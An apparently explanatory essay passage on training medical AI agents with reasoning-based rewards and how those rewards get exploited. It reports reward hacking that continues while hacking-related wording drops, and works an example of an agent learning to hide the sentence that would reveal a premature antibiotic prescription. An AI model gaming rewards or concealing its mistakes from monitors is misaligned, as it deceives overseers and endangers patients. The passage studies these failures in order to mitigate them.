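If the number of hacks rose in line with the signs of them, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and unmentioned hacks rose from 11 to 46. Anyone monitoring the model for suspicious wording would have seen a large improvement while its behaviour got worse. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, hacking-related wording stayed roughly constant. This supports the idea that pressure on the reasoning caused the drop, although the comparison covers only two runs.

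GRPO only compares attempts, so it makes little difference that guideline scores usually reward good reasoning whereas Google's penalty punished bad reasoning. Suppose four attempts at the diverticulitis case all prescribe antibiotics before the scan. In one, the agent writes that it has not confirmed the diagnosis but will treat anyway, and the judge gives the step 0.1. In the other three, it writes that the findings are typical of diverticulitis, and the judge gives the step 0.5. The advantages are −1.73 for the frank explanation and +0.58 for each of the others. Because the actions are identical, training on these scores can only change what the agent writes. It will keep prescribing too early, but it will stop writing the sentence that would have shown a reviewer the mistake.

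Google's run was not about medicine, and nobody has repeated it with a guideline score. But the mechanism doesn't depend on the subject, only on a scorer that reads the agent's reasoning and an agent that can change that text more easily than its actions.

### Reducing the risk

Scoring only actions removes the direct pressure on the reasoning. ClinGen's process reward, for example, depends only on which sub-agents the supervisor calls and for which articles. Ignoring the reasoning may lose little information about many errors. In Ghafouri's test with planted errors, showing judges the agent's reasoning did not improve their detection overall.

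An action-only score still doesn't account for good reasons to depart from a guideline, or show whether the agent used a result or merely requested it. An agent could satisfy "orders a scan before treating" by ordering one and prescribing antibiotics before the result arrives. Actions can also raise a score without helping the patient, as the extra questions in the dosing task show. A reasonable compromise is to score the claims in the agent's final report that someone can check against the record, such as "the CT showed no abscess", and to leave the reasoning before each action out of the reward.

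Bounding the step reward limits what an agent can gain by exploiting it. TrustMed-RL multiplies the evidence reward by the diagnosis reward, so evidence can never earn more than the diagnosis allows. A small bonus added to the outcome reward can still have a large effect when advantages are divided by the group's standard deviation. If four attempts all reach the right diagnosis and one earns a bonus of 0.01, their rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 1.01. The standard deviation is so small that the attempt with the bonus gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as if it had been the only one to get the diagnosis right.

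The bound must therefore still hold after normalisation, as FaithMed's weight of 0.05 does. TrustMed-RL never divides by less than 0.125, which would reduce the +1.73 to 0.06. Both limits also weaken the useful part of the signal.

Detecting whether an agent is exploiting its reward requires a separate scorer that the agent never trains on, since neither of these measures reveals it. Murphy and Saenz noticed the excessive questioning because they tested their agents without the credit. If they had reported only the training reward, the extra questions would have raised the agent's score.

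The two scorers should make different mistakes. Suppose a developer trains an agent on a compiled rule that lacks the exemption for immunocompromised patients. The agent learns to withhold antibiotics from them and still gets full marks under that rule. A judge model could catch the error if it read the original clause, but even a very capable judge could not if it read only the faulty rule. A learned scorer such as Med-PRM is another option if its labels come from a different source than the reward.

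Even a separate scorer loses some of its value each time a developer uses it to choose between versions of an agent. Murphy and Saenz tried a variant that trains asking and deciding separately, and picked its best version using the test patients. That version earned a reward of 0.248 on the high-risk patients, compared with 0.157 for the agent trained with credit. By the end of the same training run, 20 updates later, the variant's reward had fallen to 0.158. They call the 0.248 figure optimistic and plan to choose future versions on one set of patients and test them on another.

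A calibrator like GLEAN's also needs new labelled runs after training, and may need them after any other change to the agent. If training has taught the agent to write steps that the judge rates highly, wrong runs will get high scores too, and the old calibrator will overstate how likely they are to be correct.
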